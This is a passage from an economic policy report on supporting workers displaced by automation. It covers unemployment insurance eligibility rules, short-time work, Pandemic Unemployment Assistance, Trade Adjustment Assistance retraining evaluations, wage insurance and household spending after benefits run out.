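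The comparison with pensions is weakest on workers' willingness to pay. Workers who pay for other people's pensions expect to draw one themselves, but people in safe jobs don't expect to claim unemployment benefit. A full pension also often requires 35 or 40 years of contributions, whereas a bookkeeper who permanently loses her occupation at 30 may have contributed for eight years and be 37 years from retirement. Many governments have raised the pension age to save money, but they have no similar control over the age at which software takes over someone's job.

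## Irregular work, repeated job loss and people never hired

Longer benefits and sounder funding help only people who qualify for unemployment insurance. Someone who freelances, moves between short jobs or never finds a first job can lose just as much income to automation and receive no unemployment benefits.

### Getting through the entry test

To claim unemployment insurance, a person generally must have done the right kind of work for long enough and for enough pay, have left for an acceptable reason, and be free to take another job. Under the American rules, each of these conditions excludes some people.

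To qualify for American unemployment insurance, people must have worked in covered employment, because the program is funded by a tax that employers pay on their employees' wages. A freelance bookkeeper has no employer to pay that tax for her. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) identifies the self-employed, who can include platform workers such as delivery drivers, as the largest group that states generally exclude. About 16.5 million Americans were self-employed in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, and official figures may miss some contractors.

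States then check the qualifying period. According to the Department of Labor's *Monetary Entitlement*, almost all of them count wages from the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, which leaves out the latest three to six months of work. Suppose a graduate starts her first job in early January and is laid off in mid-June. The state looks at the previous calendar year, when she earned nothing. Many states will then check the four most recent completed quarters, which include January to March, but many also require wages in at least two quarters, and she has only one. In those states, she gets no benefit after more than five months of full-time work. California would pay her, because $1,300 in a single quarter is enough there.

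State unemployment insurance excludes some part-time workers because they earn too little or work too few hours. Someone who works 12 hours a week at $20 an hour earns $3,120 a quarter and works 624 hours a year. Under the rules in the Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026), she would qualify in California and Florida. She would not qualify in Washington, which requires 680 hours of work, or in Michigan, which requires at least $5,328 in one quarter or much higher earnings over the year.

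Eligibility also depends on why a worker left. States pay people who lose a job through no fault of their own, and usually refuse those who resign or commit misconduct. According to Department of Labor guidance, a disqualified person normally has to find new work, or wait out a set period, before claiming again. A clerk who expects software to replace her and resigns to look for a safer job can therefore lose cover that she would have kept by waiting to be laid off. Employers can also contest a claim, and experience rating gives them a financial reason to do so. *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) describes research by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez in which about a quarter of applicants said that their employer had tried to contest their claim.

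Finally, claimants must be able to work, available for work and looking for it in every week they claim. This rule may exclude a parent who can work only during school hours, or a displaced clerk on a full-time course that the state has not approved.

### Twelve weeks on, eight weeks off

Even if a worker passes all these tests, each gap between jobs can lower her next benefit. Suppose she repeatedly works for 12 weeks at $1,000 a week and then spends 8 weeks out of work. Her earnings average $600 a week. If the benefit is half of average earnings, she gets $300 a week, while a colleague who worked all year at the same wage gets $500, although both lose $1,000 a week when their jobs end.

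Arkansas uses a formula of this kind, averaging all four quarters. Idaho uses only the quarter with the highest wages, dividing that quarter's wages by 26. If that quarter contains a complete 12-week job, she gets $461 a week. If the timing is less lucky and it contains only nine weeks of work, she gets $346. But Idaho also gives fewer weeks of benefit to people who earned much of their year's pay in one quarter, which offsets part of the advantage.

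Florida uses the best quarter too, but caps the benefit at $275 a week and pays for at most 12 weeks in a benefit year, the 52 weeks that begin with the first claim. The first week without work is an unpaid waiting week. If she claims at the start of a gap, the year goes like this:

| Gap | Weeks without work | Weeks of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 5 |
| Third | 8 | 0 |

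She loses $24,000 in wages and receives $3,300. She cannot start a new claim in the third gap, because a claimant who exhausts the benefit must wait until the benefit year ends. A state with a 26-week limit would have paid her for 23 of the 24 weeks. The longer limit would not have helped the worker under the 1935 rules, who earned only three weeks of benefit at a time from short jobs.

To claim again the following year, a person must have worked since the first claim began. In 2021 Florida required earnings of three times the weekly benefit, which this worker earns in a few days, and other states required up to ten times. Someone who has found no work does not qualify in any state, and someone who has found only odd days may qualify for a tiny benefit based on those wages. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, notes that this tends to happen in long recessions.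 In December 2020 Congress let states continue the original benefit instead.

France has changed its benefit formula in a way that hurts people who work irregularly. It used to average earnings over days worked alone, but since October 2021 it has also counted many of the days between jobs. Before the change, Unédic estimated that up to 1.15 million people starting claims in the first year would get a daily benefit that was lower, on average by 17 per cent, though they could draw it for longer. Ministers argued that the old formula favoured people who alternated between full-time contracts and unemployment over people who earned the same total from steady part-time work.

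That complaint was fair where workers and employers arranged short contracts to take advantage of the benefit rules. It is much weaker where automation keeps ending jobs, because a worker's earlier unemployment reduces their benefit the next time they lose a job. Charging employers for frequent short contracts addresses the abuse more directly, and France also began doing this in a limited number of industries in 2022.

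### Who applies, and who doesn't

Take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, is hard to measure, and the most quoted American figure does not measure it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023) reports a survey from February and May 2022. Of 4,149,000 unemployed people, 26 per cent had applied for benefit since their last job, 2,998,000 (72 per cent) had not, and the rest did not answer.

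The bureau counted only unemployed people who had worked in the previous 12 months, about two thirds of the total, and anyone waiting for a former employer to recall them. Fortune (2023) was wrong to report that only about a quarter of "eligible recipients" had applied, because the count included people who had no right to benefit. Munis was also wrong to apply the figure to unemployed people in general, because the count left out about a third of them. If nobody in that third had applied, the share for all the unemployed would be about 17 per cent.

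Non-applicants gave these main reasons, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Main reason for not applying | Share of non-applicants |
|---|---|
| Reason for leaving, or work not covered | 31.9% |
| Not enough past work | 12.0% |
| Had already exhausted benefit | 1.7% |
| Other doubts about eligibility | 9.5% |
| Expected to start work soon | 16.8% |
| Did not need the money or want the hassle | 5.4% |
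| Did not know about benefit or how to apply | 2.8% |
| Problems with the application | 1.5% |
| Disliked unemployment insurance | 0.5% |
| Other or no reason given | about 18% |

Over half of those who did not apply for benefits thought they were ineligible. Nobody checked whether they were right, and some probably could have claimed. Among union members and others covered by a union contract, 57 per cent applied, compared with 24 per cent of other workers. They may have had help applying, though they also tend to have steadier jobs. The timing of the survey also matters, because more than two fifths of those counted had been out of work for less than five weeks.

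Even among people who applied, only 55 per cent had received any benefit. Young people were the least likely to have applied or received benefit. About 8 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 had applied and 3 per cent had received benefit, compared with 31 and 18 per cent of those aged 25 to 54. These figures leave out people who have never worked, so they overstate how much unemployment insurance helps the young.

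Better administration would help some people who apply for unemployment benefits. NELP (2025), a workers' rights organisation, found that applicants still faced slow decisions, difficult websites and unanswered phones. But even if a state fixed these problems, its eligibility rules would still exclude a freelance bookkeeper or a graduate who had earned wages in only one quarter.

### Paying for part of a week or part of a year

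Unemployment insurance can also cover people who have some work. Most American states pay a partial benefit to people who work less than full time and earn less than their weekly benefit. These states ignore a small amount of earnings and subtract the rest from the benefit. If a claimant with a $300 weekly benefit earns $200 from a day's work, Arkansas ignores the first $120, so she receives $220 in benefit and has $420 in all. California ignores only a quarter of her wages, so she receives $150 in benefit and has $350 in all.

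In Arkansas, someone on benefits who earns more than $120 gains nothing by working a few more hours, because each extra dollar of pay reduces the benefit by a dollar. Minnesota reduces it by 50 cents for each dollar earned, which is better for people who piece together a living from small jobs. But this costs more and can support someone in part-time work that never leads to anything better.

France goes much further for actors, musicians and technicians, whose jobs may last a day. Since the 1960s these workers, the *intermittents du spectacle*, have had their own rules within unemployment insurance. They qualify with 507 hours of work in 12 months, about a third of a full-time year. Performers paid by the show can count each show as 12 hours, so 43 shows are enough. Workers who qualify can claim benefits between jobs for a year, with fewer days of benefit in months when they work more.

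France's unemployment insurance scheme for performing-arts workers suits recurring joblessness well, but it depends on money from other workers. If someone is out of work for 8 weeks in every 20, benefits at half pay cost a third of her wages (0.5 × 8 ÷ 12). Contributions are roughly 11 per cent of pay in the performing arts and about 4 per cent in ordinary jobs. The French audit court found that benefits exceeded contributions by about €1 billion in 2010. Unédic later put the extra cost of the scheme at only about €320 million a year, because many recipients would have claimed benefits under the ordinary rules.

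The sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger has argued that the scheme also encourages short jobs. A producer can hire a technician only for the days of filming and leave the fund to pay for the days between jobs. The number of people in the scheme grew faster than the amount of work. France can afford this for a small profession, but if half the workforce worked this way, too few people would be in steady jobs to subsidise it.

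### Sharing out the hours

Governments can also try to prevent layoffs. Under Germany's short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, a company with too little work cuts hours rather than staff, and the employment agency replaces 60 per cent of the net pay that workers lose, or 67 per cent for those with children. A clerk with no children whose monthly take-home pay falls from €2,000 to €1,200 would get €480 of the lost €800. About six million people were on short-time work in April 2020.

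Germany subsidises short-time work only when the loss of work is temporary, normally for up to 12 months, which ministers can extend to 24. This suits a factory waiting for orders to recover. If software has permanently taken over 40 per cent of an office's work, the subsidy only postpones layoffs and keeps the clerks in a shrinking occupation for a year.

When demand does not return, short-time work may only delay job losses. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais, in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), found that the Italian scheme saved jobs during the slump after 2008 while the payments lasted, but brought workers little lasting gain. It also kept some of them at weaker firms when stronger ones could have hired them. Germany has a separate version for permanent job losses, which moves workers to a transfer company for up to 12 months while they look for another job. That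 is closer to what a displaced clerk needs, but it usually depends on the employer agreeing to set it up and share the cost.

American states have their own version, called work sharing, but Evermore suggests that many employers did not know about it or fully use it during the pandemic.

### The pandemic experiment with the self-employed

In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for people outside regular unemployment insurance, including the self-employed, platform workers and people with short work histories. It was the first nationwide American programme to cover them. Federal taxpayers paid for it, so claimants didn't need a record of contributions. At first, they only had to certify that they had lost work for a listed reason related to COVID-19.

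States received 8.0 million applications for PUA by the end of May, according to *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. PUA eventually paid $131.8 billion, nearly as much as states paid in regular unemployment benefits over the same period.

Payment was slow in many places. Officials often had to refuse a claimant regular benefits before they could consider PUA, and Wisconsin's old computer system could not pay anyone it had refused. Wisconsin also checked each application by hand. It made fewer than 1,000 first payments in May and about 17,000 in July. New York accepted claimants' own statements and made about 568,000 first payments in May, though people there still waited weeks and called the agency dozens of times. Of 36 recipients in Arizona and New York who told GAO how long they had waited, 13 said more than two months. CBS News, citing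 another GAO review, reported that most states also began by paying the minimum instead of working out what each person had earned.

The rapid rollout of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) allowed fraud. By May 2020 international crime rings were submitting false claims, and some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block these claims. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) reports that 10.8 per cent of PUA claims showed signs of possible fraud, such as the use of a dead person's Social Security number. By March 2023 states had identified nearly $35 billion in overpayments, made up of $20 billion in PUA and the rest in the weekly supplement paid with it.

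The Labor Department reports a higher figure, an improper payment rate of 35.9 per cent. According to AEI, a think tank critical of the programme, officials knew that 17.0 per cent of the money was overpaid and could not establish whether another 17.4 per cent was valid, so the 35.9 per cent is not a fraud rate. Some overpayments did not result from a mistake by the claimant. Several states had asked people only once why they were out of work, then learned in the autumn of 2020 that they needed a reason for every week. They had to treat anyone who did not reply when asked again as overpaid.

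During the pandemic, Americans with both wages and self-employment income often received unemployment benefits based only on their wages. A musician with a small part-time job might qualify for a small regular benefit, which ruled out Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the programme for self-employed people, even if most of her income came from concerts. Congress added $100 a week for such people in December 2020, but some states never set up the payment.

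PUA seems to have helped the workers it reached. The Regulatory Review's *Post-Pandemic Reforms to Unemployment Insurance* summarises research by Juhyun Bae, who found that financial hardship and depression rose among these workers when 16 states ended the expanded benefits early. PUA expired nationwide in September 2021, and most of the self-employed have had no cover since.

The programme showed that a government can pay millions of self-employed people at short notice, and that it should build the identity checks beforehand. It is weaker evidence on whether unemployment insurance could cover them permanently, because in April 2020 officials already knew why a hairdresser had no customers, which they usually would not under a permanent scheme.

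### Why the self-employed are hard to insure

In normal times, officials need to know why someone's income fell. An employer can confirm that a clerk's job ended, and when. But if a freelance translator's income falls from $900 to $400 a week, her clients may have switched to software, or she may have raised her prices or taken time off. Her tax return looks the same in each case. Moral hazard is therefore a bigger problem than with employees, because freelancers have some control over the loss itself as well as how hard they look for work afterwards. If the insurance is voluntary, people who expect to lose work have the most reason to buy it, which pushes up the price for everyone else.

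Several countries require self-employed people to prove that their business has failed before they can receive unemployment benefits. In November 2019, France introduced a benefit of about €800 a month for up to six months, at first only for self-employed people whose business had gone through insolvency proceedings. The government expected nearly 30,000 recipients a year, but only about a thousand people received it in the first two years. France loosened the conditions in 2022. Spain made cover compulsory for most self-employed people in 2019. Those who close their business for economic reasons generally have to show losses of more than 10 per cent of a year's income, and the scheme's administrators have refused a large share of claims.

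Requiring self-employed people to prove that their business has closed keeps out false claims, but it works badly for those who lose work to automation. A translator is more likely to lose clients one by one than to go bankrupt suddenly. By the time she can prove that her business has failed, she may have spent her savings keeping it open.

South Korea has relied more on the companies that buy the work. It extended employment insurance to artists in December 2020, to groups such as insurance agents and parcel couriers in July 2021, and to delivery riders and drivers who find work through apps in January 2022. The worker and the company share the contributions, and the platforms supply records of what they pay workers. Some of these workers can also claim if they give up the work after a large fall in income, which is much closer to the translator's problem. The records cannot show why a rider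 logged off, so the scheme still needs rules about work search and waiting periods. No such records exist for someone who sells to hundreds of private customers. For platform workers, though, the lack of an employer is no longer a good reason to refuse cover, because the platform already records what they earned and when.

### No first job, no claim

Graduates who have never been hired are even harder to cover with unemployment insurance, because they have no lost wage to replace and have made no contributions. They are also among the people most likely to be affected by AI so far, since the weakness in office jobs exposed to AI has come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. About 1.2 million Americans earned a bachelor's degree in 2024, and Equitable Growth points out that unemployment insurance excludes almost all new entrants to the labor market who fail to find work.

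Unemployment insurance can cover people who have never been hired. Denmark lets people who complete a vocational or university course join an unemployment fund straight away and draw a reduced benefit from a month after they finish. The government accepts the course in place of a work record, and graduates have to look for work like any other claimant. In 2023, Denmark cut how long graduates can claim from two years to one, and lowered the rate after three months for most of those under 30. School leavers who have not completed a qualifying course are not eligible and have to turn to their families or to social assistance.

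## Retraining and wage top-ups

Benefits replace part of a lost wage, but they don't get a payroll clerk into another occupation. Governments mostly rely on retraining for that. A few have also tried wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

Retraining makes sense only if a job follows the course, someone can predict which skills that job will need, and the job lasts long enough to repay the cost. Automation makes all three less certain.

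### What a course has to earn back

Suppose a year-long course costs $8,000 in fees, and the clerk gives up $22,000 that she could have earned in the meantime. The training then costs $30,000 in total, whoever pays for it. If it adds g dollars a year to her pay for T years, and she has a chance p of getting a job that uses it, the expected net gain is

p × g × T − cost.

The table assumes that the new skill adds $6,000 a year.

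| Years the skill stays useful | Net gain if she is sure of the job | Annual return if she is sure of the job | Net gain if she has an even chance of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $90,000 | 19% | $30,000 |
| 10 | $30,000 | 15% | $0 |
| 7 | $12,000 | 9% | −$9,000 |
| 5 | $0 | 0% | −$15,000 |
| 3 | −$12,000 | negative | −$21,000 |

Cutting the time the skill stays useful from 20 years to 10 lowers the annual return by only about four percentage points, but cutting it from 10 years to 5 eliminates the return. Starting late in a career also shortens the payback period. A clerk who starts the course at 57 and retires at 65 has seven years to earn the money back, however long the skill stays useful.

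### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest American attempt to retrain displaced workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the program's first six years or so. The law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and the tariff commission interpreted that requirement even more strictly than it was written. The first approvals came in November 1969.

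Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration tightened it again, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years. So few people applied that one expert thought many workers believed the programme had been abolished.

By the 2000s, three or more workers, their employer, a union or a state office could petition for Trade Adjustment Assistance. A Labor Department investigator then decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoffs. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off between one year before the petition and two years after the decision. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) describes what these workers could claim under rules passed in 2002. The programme paid for courses that could last more than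 two years and extended weekly income support at the same rate as unemployment insurance. Workers in full-time training could normally draw 104 weeks of support in all, the same as the Danish maximum, and another 26 weeks if they needed remedial classes.

Few workers displaced by imports ever received this help. Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American jobs over a longer period of rising trade. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, but three years of coverage at that rate comes to only about 390,000 workers. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now helps only people who had already been approved.

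A programme that depends on the cause of a layoff would be even harder to run for AI than for trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) point out in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that investigators already needed considerable discretion to tell the effects of trade from those of new technology. If a bank cuts 200 clerks in a year when it also adopts AI, moves work abroad and loses customers, nobody can say which clerks the software replaced. If the bank froze hiring instead, there would be no laid-off workers to file a petition. Leibenluft concludes that most help should go to displaced workers regardless of the cause, with extra support for unusual shocks.

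### Did the training pay?

Two research companies, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, evaluated the programme for the Labor Department. They matched participants with people on unemployment insurance who were not eligible for TAA but had similar ages, education, work histories and local job markets. They followed both groups for about four years. They could not assign places at random because every eligible worker had a legal right to one.

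Participants at first fell behind non-participants because they spent an average of 79.8 weeks in the programme, while many non-participants went back to work. By the fourth year, about as many participants as non-participants had jobs, but participants earned either about the same or $3,300 a year less, depending on the comparison group. Of those who had taken occupational training and were working, only 37 per cent had a job in the field they had trained for. Assuming an even chance that trainees would use their new skill would therefore have been optimistic for this programme, though a course can also help in other jobs.

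D'Amico and Schochet put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant. Participants lost $26,837 of this, even with their benefits counted, and everyone else lost $26,965. To benefit overall, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the main comparison group from the fifth year until they retired. The calculation excludes any value the programme had in making free trade politically acceptable.

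Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable result by using the fact that some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Within each industry, the department assigned cases largely by workload, so similar workers could get different decisions by luck. This allowed Hyman to compare about 300,000 workers over two decades. Being assigned an investigator with an approval rate ten percentage points higher raised a petition's chance of approval by about six points.

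Workers who got into the programme gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. The advantage was largest soon after training and had disappeared by the tenth year.

One likely reason for the conflict is that workers who qualified for TAA had worse prospects than others with similar records. In a simple comparison of Hyman's data, approved workers earned $964 a year less than those whom investigators refused. When he used the chance assignment of cases to investigators instead, approved workers earned $10,256 a year more. Over the period, that gain would add up to more than the $50,000 estimate, probably because the two estimates treat gaps in the earnings records differently. Mathematica's matching was far more careful than a simple comparison,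 but it could not account for unrecorded differences between workers.

Timing also hurt the Mathematica group. Most of its members lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and about half of the trainees finished their courses after the 2008 recession had begun. People in the comparison group had often found work before the recession. About half of the participants drew income support without taking a course the programme paid for, and they had the worst results.

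D'Amico and Schochet suggest that four years may have been too short to see the full benefit of training. Hyman's results make this less convincing, because the gains he found came early and then shrank.

Hyman's design accounts better for hidden differences between workers, so it gives better evidence on whether the programme raised earnings. But his estimate comes from borderline petitions, whose approval depended on how strict the investigator was, so it may not hold for workers at plants that imports had clearly destroyed. A gain of $10,000 a year is also surprisingly large for people who had earned about $27,000 before the layoff and mostly took vocational courses. Even with gains of that size, Hyman puts the programme's annual return at only 0 to 9.1 per cent, though he considers this a lower bound.

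For automation, the most important finding is that the gains faded. Hyman thinks this happened because the skills went out of date, since the gains faded only in states where courses were short. Workers gave up $10,000 in earnings during training, then gained about $60,000 afterwards. The courses cost about $20,000, which brings the total cost to roughly $30,000, excluding income support. If the skills had gone out of date twice as fast, the later gain would have halved to about $30,000, barely covering that cost.

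### What works better than an ordinary course

David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined more than 200 evaluations of training, job search help and similar programmes in *What Works?* (2018). On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year after they ended but a clearer positive effect two or three years later, especially if they taught skills. The gains were larger for women and for people who had been unemployed for a long time, and programmes were more likely to help during recessions. One explanation is that workers who spend a year in training miss fewer chances to work when jobs are scarce.

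That is encouraging for a long transition, but few evaluations follow people for ten years, so the average could hide the kind of fading that Hyman found. American programmes also have a poor record. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied more than 23 million periods of participation in the main US public employment programme, run under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Most participants receive only light help, such as job search advice, and about 5 per cent receive any retraining. Around 45 per cent of participants whose jobs were on record returned to their old industry, and 27 per cent to the same occupation.

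Jacobs and Canedy scored each participant from −1 to 1 according to changes in pay and in how routine the work was. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Most of the successes came from higher pay rather than a move to less routine work, and some of those gains may only be recoveries from an unusually bad year. The figures also leave out people who never found another job, which probably makes the programme look more successful than it was.

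Choosing a course is part of the problem, because American trainees can spend their vouchers on more than 75,000 programmes and have little comparable information on results. About 200,000 people a year receive vouchers, worth around $2,500 on average. That would pay for a short certificate for the payroll clerk, but would cover less than a third of the $8,000 course.

Sector programmes instead train people for one industry, such as health care or information technology, and teach the skills local employers say they need. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues, in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), examined randomised trials of programmes that also screened applicants and gave them practical support. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent, largely because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations. Because the trials assigned places at random, this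 is stronger evidence than either TAA evaluation.

These programmes are hard to expand. They screen for people who are likely to finish, and the trials mainly involved low-wage workers rather than accountants losing a professional salary. A programme that places 100 technicians in a city each year might not be able to place 5,000, because employers there may not need that many.

Apprenticeships involve less guesswork because an employer has already hired the trainee. Jacobs and Canedy found the highest rates of success among apprentices, but apprenticeships made up only about 2 per cent of WIOA training in 2023–24. Employers choose their apprentices, so some of that success may be due to who was chosen rather than the training.

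### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the same public system. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared people who trained with similar people who received only job search help. Before 2020, training raised the earnings of people from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter. In 2022–24 the gain was about $3,000 a quarter. At that rate, the $30,000 course would pay for itself in two and a half years.

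Most of the increase came from people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, while learning skills that complement AI contributed less. An August 2025 version of the study found that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained about 29 per cent less than AI-exposed trainees in general. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that highly exposed trainees commonly included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, while movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed. The results give little support to the popular advice that displaced office workers should all learn to work with AI.

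These gains are less certain than they look. The researchers followed earnings for only three quarters after training, so they could not tell whether the gains lasted. They had complete job records for only a minority of trainees. Caseworkers also helped decide who could train and may have chosen people with better prospects, although the two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand.

The gains were also concentrated in the years when employers were most short of staff. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. Card, Kluve and Weber found instead that programmes did better in recessions. Both could be right if people give up less to train in a slump but employers reward training more in a boom. The worry for automation is that AI-exposed workers may have done well after 2021 because of a labour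 shortage that AI might end.

Some workers exposed to AI are better placed to change jobs than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* ranks occupations by worker characteristics that help people through a job change. Of the 34.7 million American workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. These estimates may help governments decide whom to help first, but they don't measure whether there will be jobs for those workers.

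### Paying people to take a worse-paid job

Wage insurance pays people to take jobs that already exist, so nobody has to predict which skills employers will want. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over, who have less time to benefit from retraining. The insurance covered half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. In the main version, which ran from 2009, someone whose wage fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. People earning more than $50,000 in the new job were normally not eligible.

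The payment changes which job offers are worth accepting. The clerk with a benefit of $600 a week was better off refusing a job that paid $550. Wage insurance based on her old wage of $1,000 would add $225 a week to the new job's pay, giving her $775, which is $175 more than her benefit. But she would reach the $10,000 maximum after about 44 weeks, and her weekly income would then fall to $550.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age limit to measure the effect. They studied 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who were slightly younger. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the difference at the same age among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

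Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. This effect had disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, or about 26 per cent, not counting the insurance payments. Nearly all of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The researchers found no sign that eligibility led people to accept lower wages or worse employers. They calculate that extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost of the insurance.

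Workers eligible for wage insurance were no more likely than others to change industry or move to another area, so it did not help people into growing industries as some supporters had hoped.

The comparison also needs care because the younger workers could take TAA training and draw extended benefits. People on a two-year course work less while they study, so a four-year study captures most of the work lost to retraining but only part of the later benefit. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, followed 2,030 TAA workers in Virginia for longer. In the first three years, those aged 50 to 54 were more likely to have a job than those aged 45 to 49. After that, employment was about the same in both groups, and the older group's earnings, relative to their old wages, were slightly lower. Wage insurance and retraining seem to have led to similar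 long-run results, but with wage insurance people returned to work sooner.

Earlier schemes in other countries had less success. Canada tested a more generous payment that covered 75 per cent of the gap between old and new wages, but only for people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Many could not, and the effects were small. Germany required workers over 50 to apply before they started a new job, and few did. The first American version, in 2002, also had a 26-week deadline and made people choose between wage insurance and training. Take-up rose after Congress relaxed the rules in 2009, yet only about 30,000 people received payments over the next 12 years.

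A national scheme might not work as well as this small one. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of Americans starting unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know which applicants were. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that if most displaced workers were eligible, employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference. Some of the money would then go to employers rather than workers.

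### When jobs return, keep ending or run out

There is a good case for both retraining and wage top-ups in a long transition. Retraining suits a 35-year-old clerk who can move into an occupation with vacancies and use the skill for 20 years, if her income support lasts as long as the course. The United States has no general replacement for TAA's two years of support. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a bill Ron Wyden introduced in the U.S. Senate, would create "transition wages" for people who retrain.

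Wage insurance is usually the better choice for a clerk of 57. It can also get younger workers back into a job before employers penalise them for a long gap. But it covers little of a lasting loss. Someone whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 for ten years loses $100,000 and receives $10,000 in wage insurance. Taking a worse job can also count against an office worker who later applies for a better one, as Farber and colleagues found.

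Retraining pays off much less when workers lose their jobs repeatedly. If automation ends each new occupation after three years, the clerk loses $12,000 every time she takes the $30,000 course, even if she always gets the job. Only short, cheap courses can pay for themselves that fast. A three-month course that costs $2,000 in fees and $5,500 in lost earnings, and raises earnings by $3,000 a year, recovers its cost in two and a half years. Employers could teach such skills on the job, but they have little reason to pay for the training if they expect software to take over the work soon.

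Wage insurance would need different rules if people kept losing jobs. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $1,000 a week to $800 and then, after another layoff, to $640. A scheme that covers half the drop from the previous job pays her $100 a week after the first layoff and $80 after the second, though she now earns $360 less than she did originally. If the scheme always used her original wage, it would pay her $180 after the second layoff. That would reflect her total loss much better, but it would cost more and sometimes require records of what she earned many years earlier.

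Under lasting job scarcity, retraining, like searching harder, mostly changes who gets the available jobs. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found evidence of this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), a large French trial of job search help for educated young people. Some of the participants' gains came at the expense of other jobseekers, particularly where the labour market was weak. Training could still add jobs by filling vacancies that nobody was qualified for, but in this scenario there are too few of these.

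Wage insurance does slightly better, because employers may create some jobs at lower wages if the government tops them up. But those jobs would need a permanent subsidy, and wage insurance lasts only two years. The payment is also based on a previous wage, so graduates who have never had one get nothing. People who can't find work get nothing either, so the scheme costs little when jobs are scarce but doesn't help most of the people who need money.

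## Support after unemployment benefit runs out

A payroll clerk who is still out of work when her unemployment insurance ends has to live on savings, her family or social assistance.

### The month the money stops

In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to follow 182,000 American households that received unemployment benefit between January 2014 and June 2016. Their main comparison covers states where benefits lasted six months, so households could know in advance when the money would stop. Spending on everything except durable goods fell by 6 per cent when the job ended, by less than 1 per cent a month during the benefit, and by 12 per cent when the benefit ran out, which was more than all the earlier drops combined.

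People cut back on necessities when their benefit runs out. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Consumer spending during unemployment*, grocery spending fell by 16 per cent, drugstore purchases by 15 per cent and out-of-pocket medical spending by 14 per cent. Spending stayed low for at least five months, so households were not just using up food they had already bought. In Florida, where benefits lasted four months, the sharp drop came after four months instead of six, which is good evidence that the loss of benefit caused it.

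Most economic models predict that people who expect their income to fall will save beforehand and cut their spending gradually. Ganong and Noel could match the data only by assuming that about a third of households at this stage live from month to month. This is a problem for the argument for time limits, which assumes that claimants look ahead and search harder as the limit approaches. The chance of finding a job did rise in the last month of benefit, but only from 19 to 26 per cent.

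Ganong and Noel calculate that extending benefits protects people's spending four times as effectively as raising the weekly amount. Extensions remain the better option even after counting the cost of longer unemployment. But the data come from years when jobs were becoming easier to find, and they exclude claimants whose benefits were not paid directly into a bank account.

Jesse Rothstein and Robert Valletta's *Scraping By* (2017) used household surveys from the American recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 to study what replaced unemployment benefit after it ran out. Food aid and other programmes replaced only a small part of the lost benefit in the following six months, and family poverty rose substantially. More people also reported a disability. If recent surveys are a guide, many had little in savings. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey cited by Equitable Growth, 37 per cent of Americans could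 not have covered a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

### What a means test takes into account

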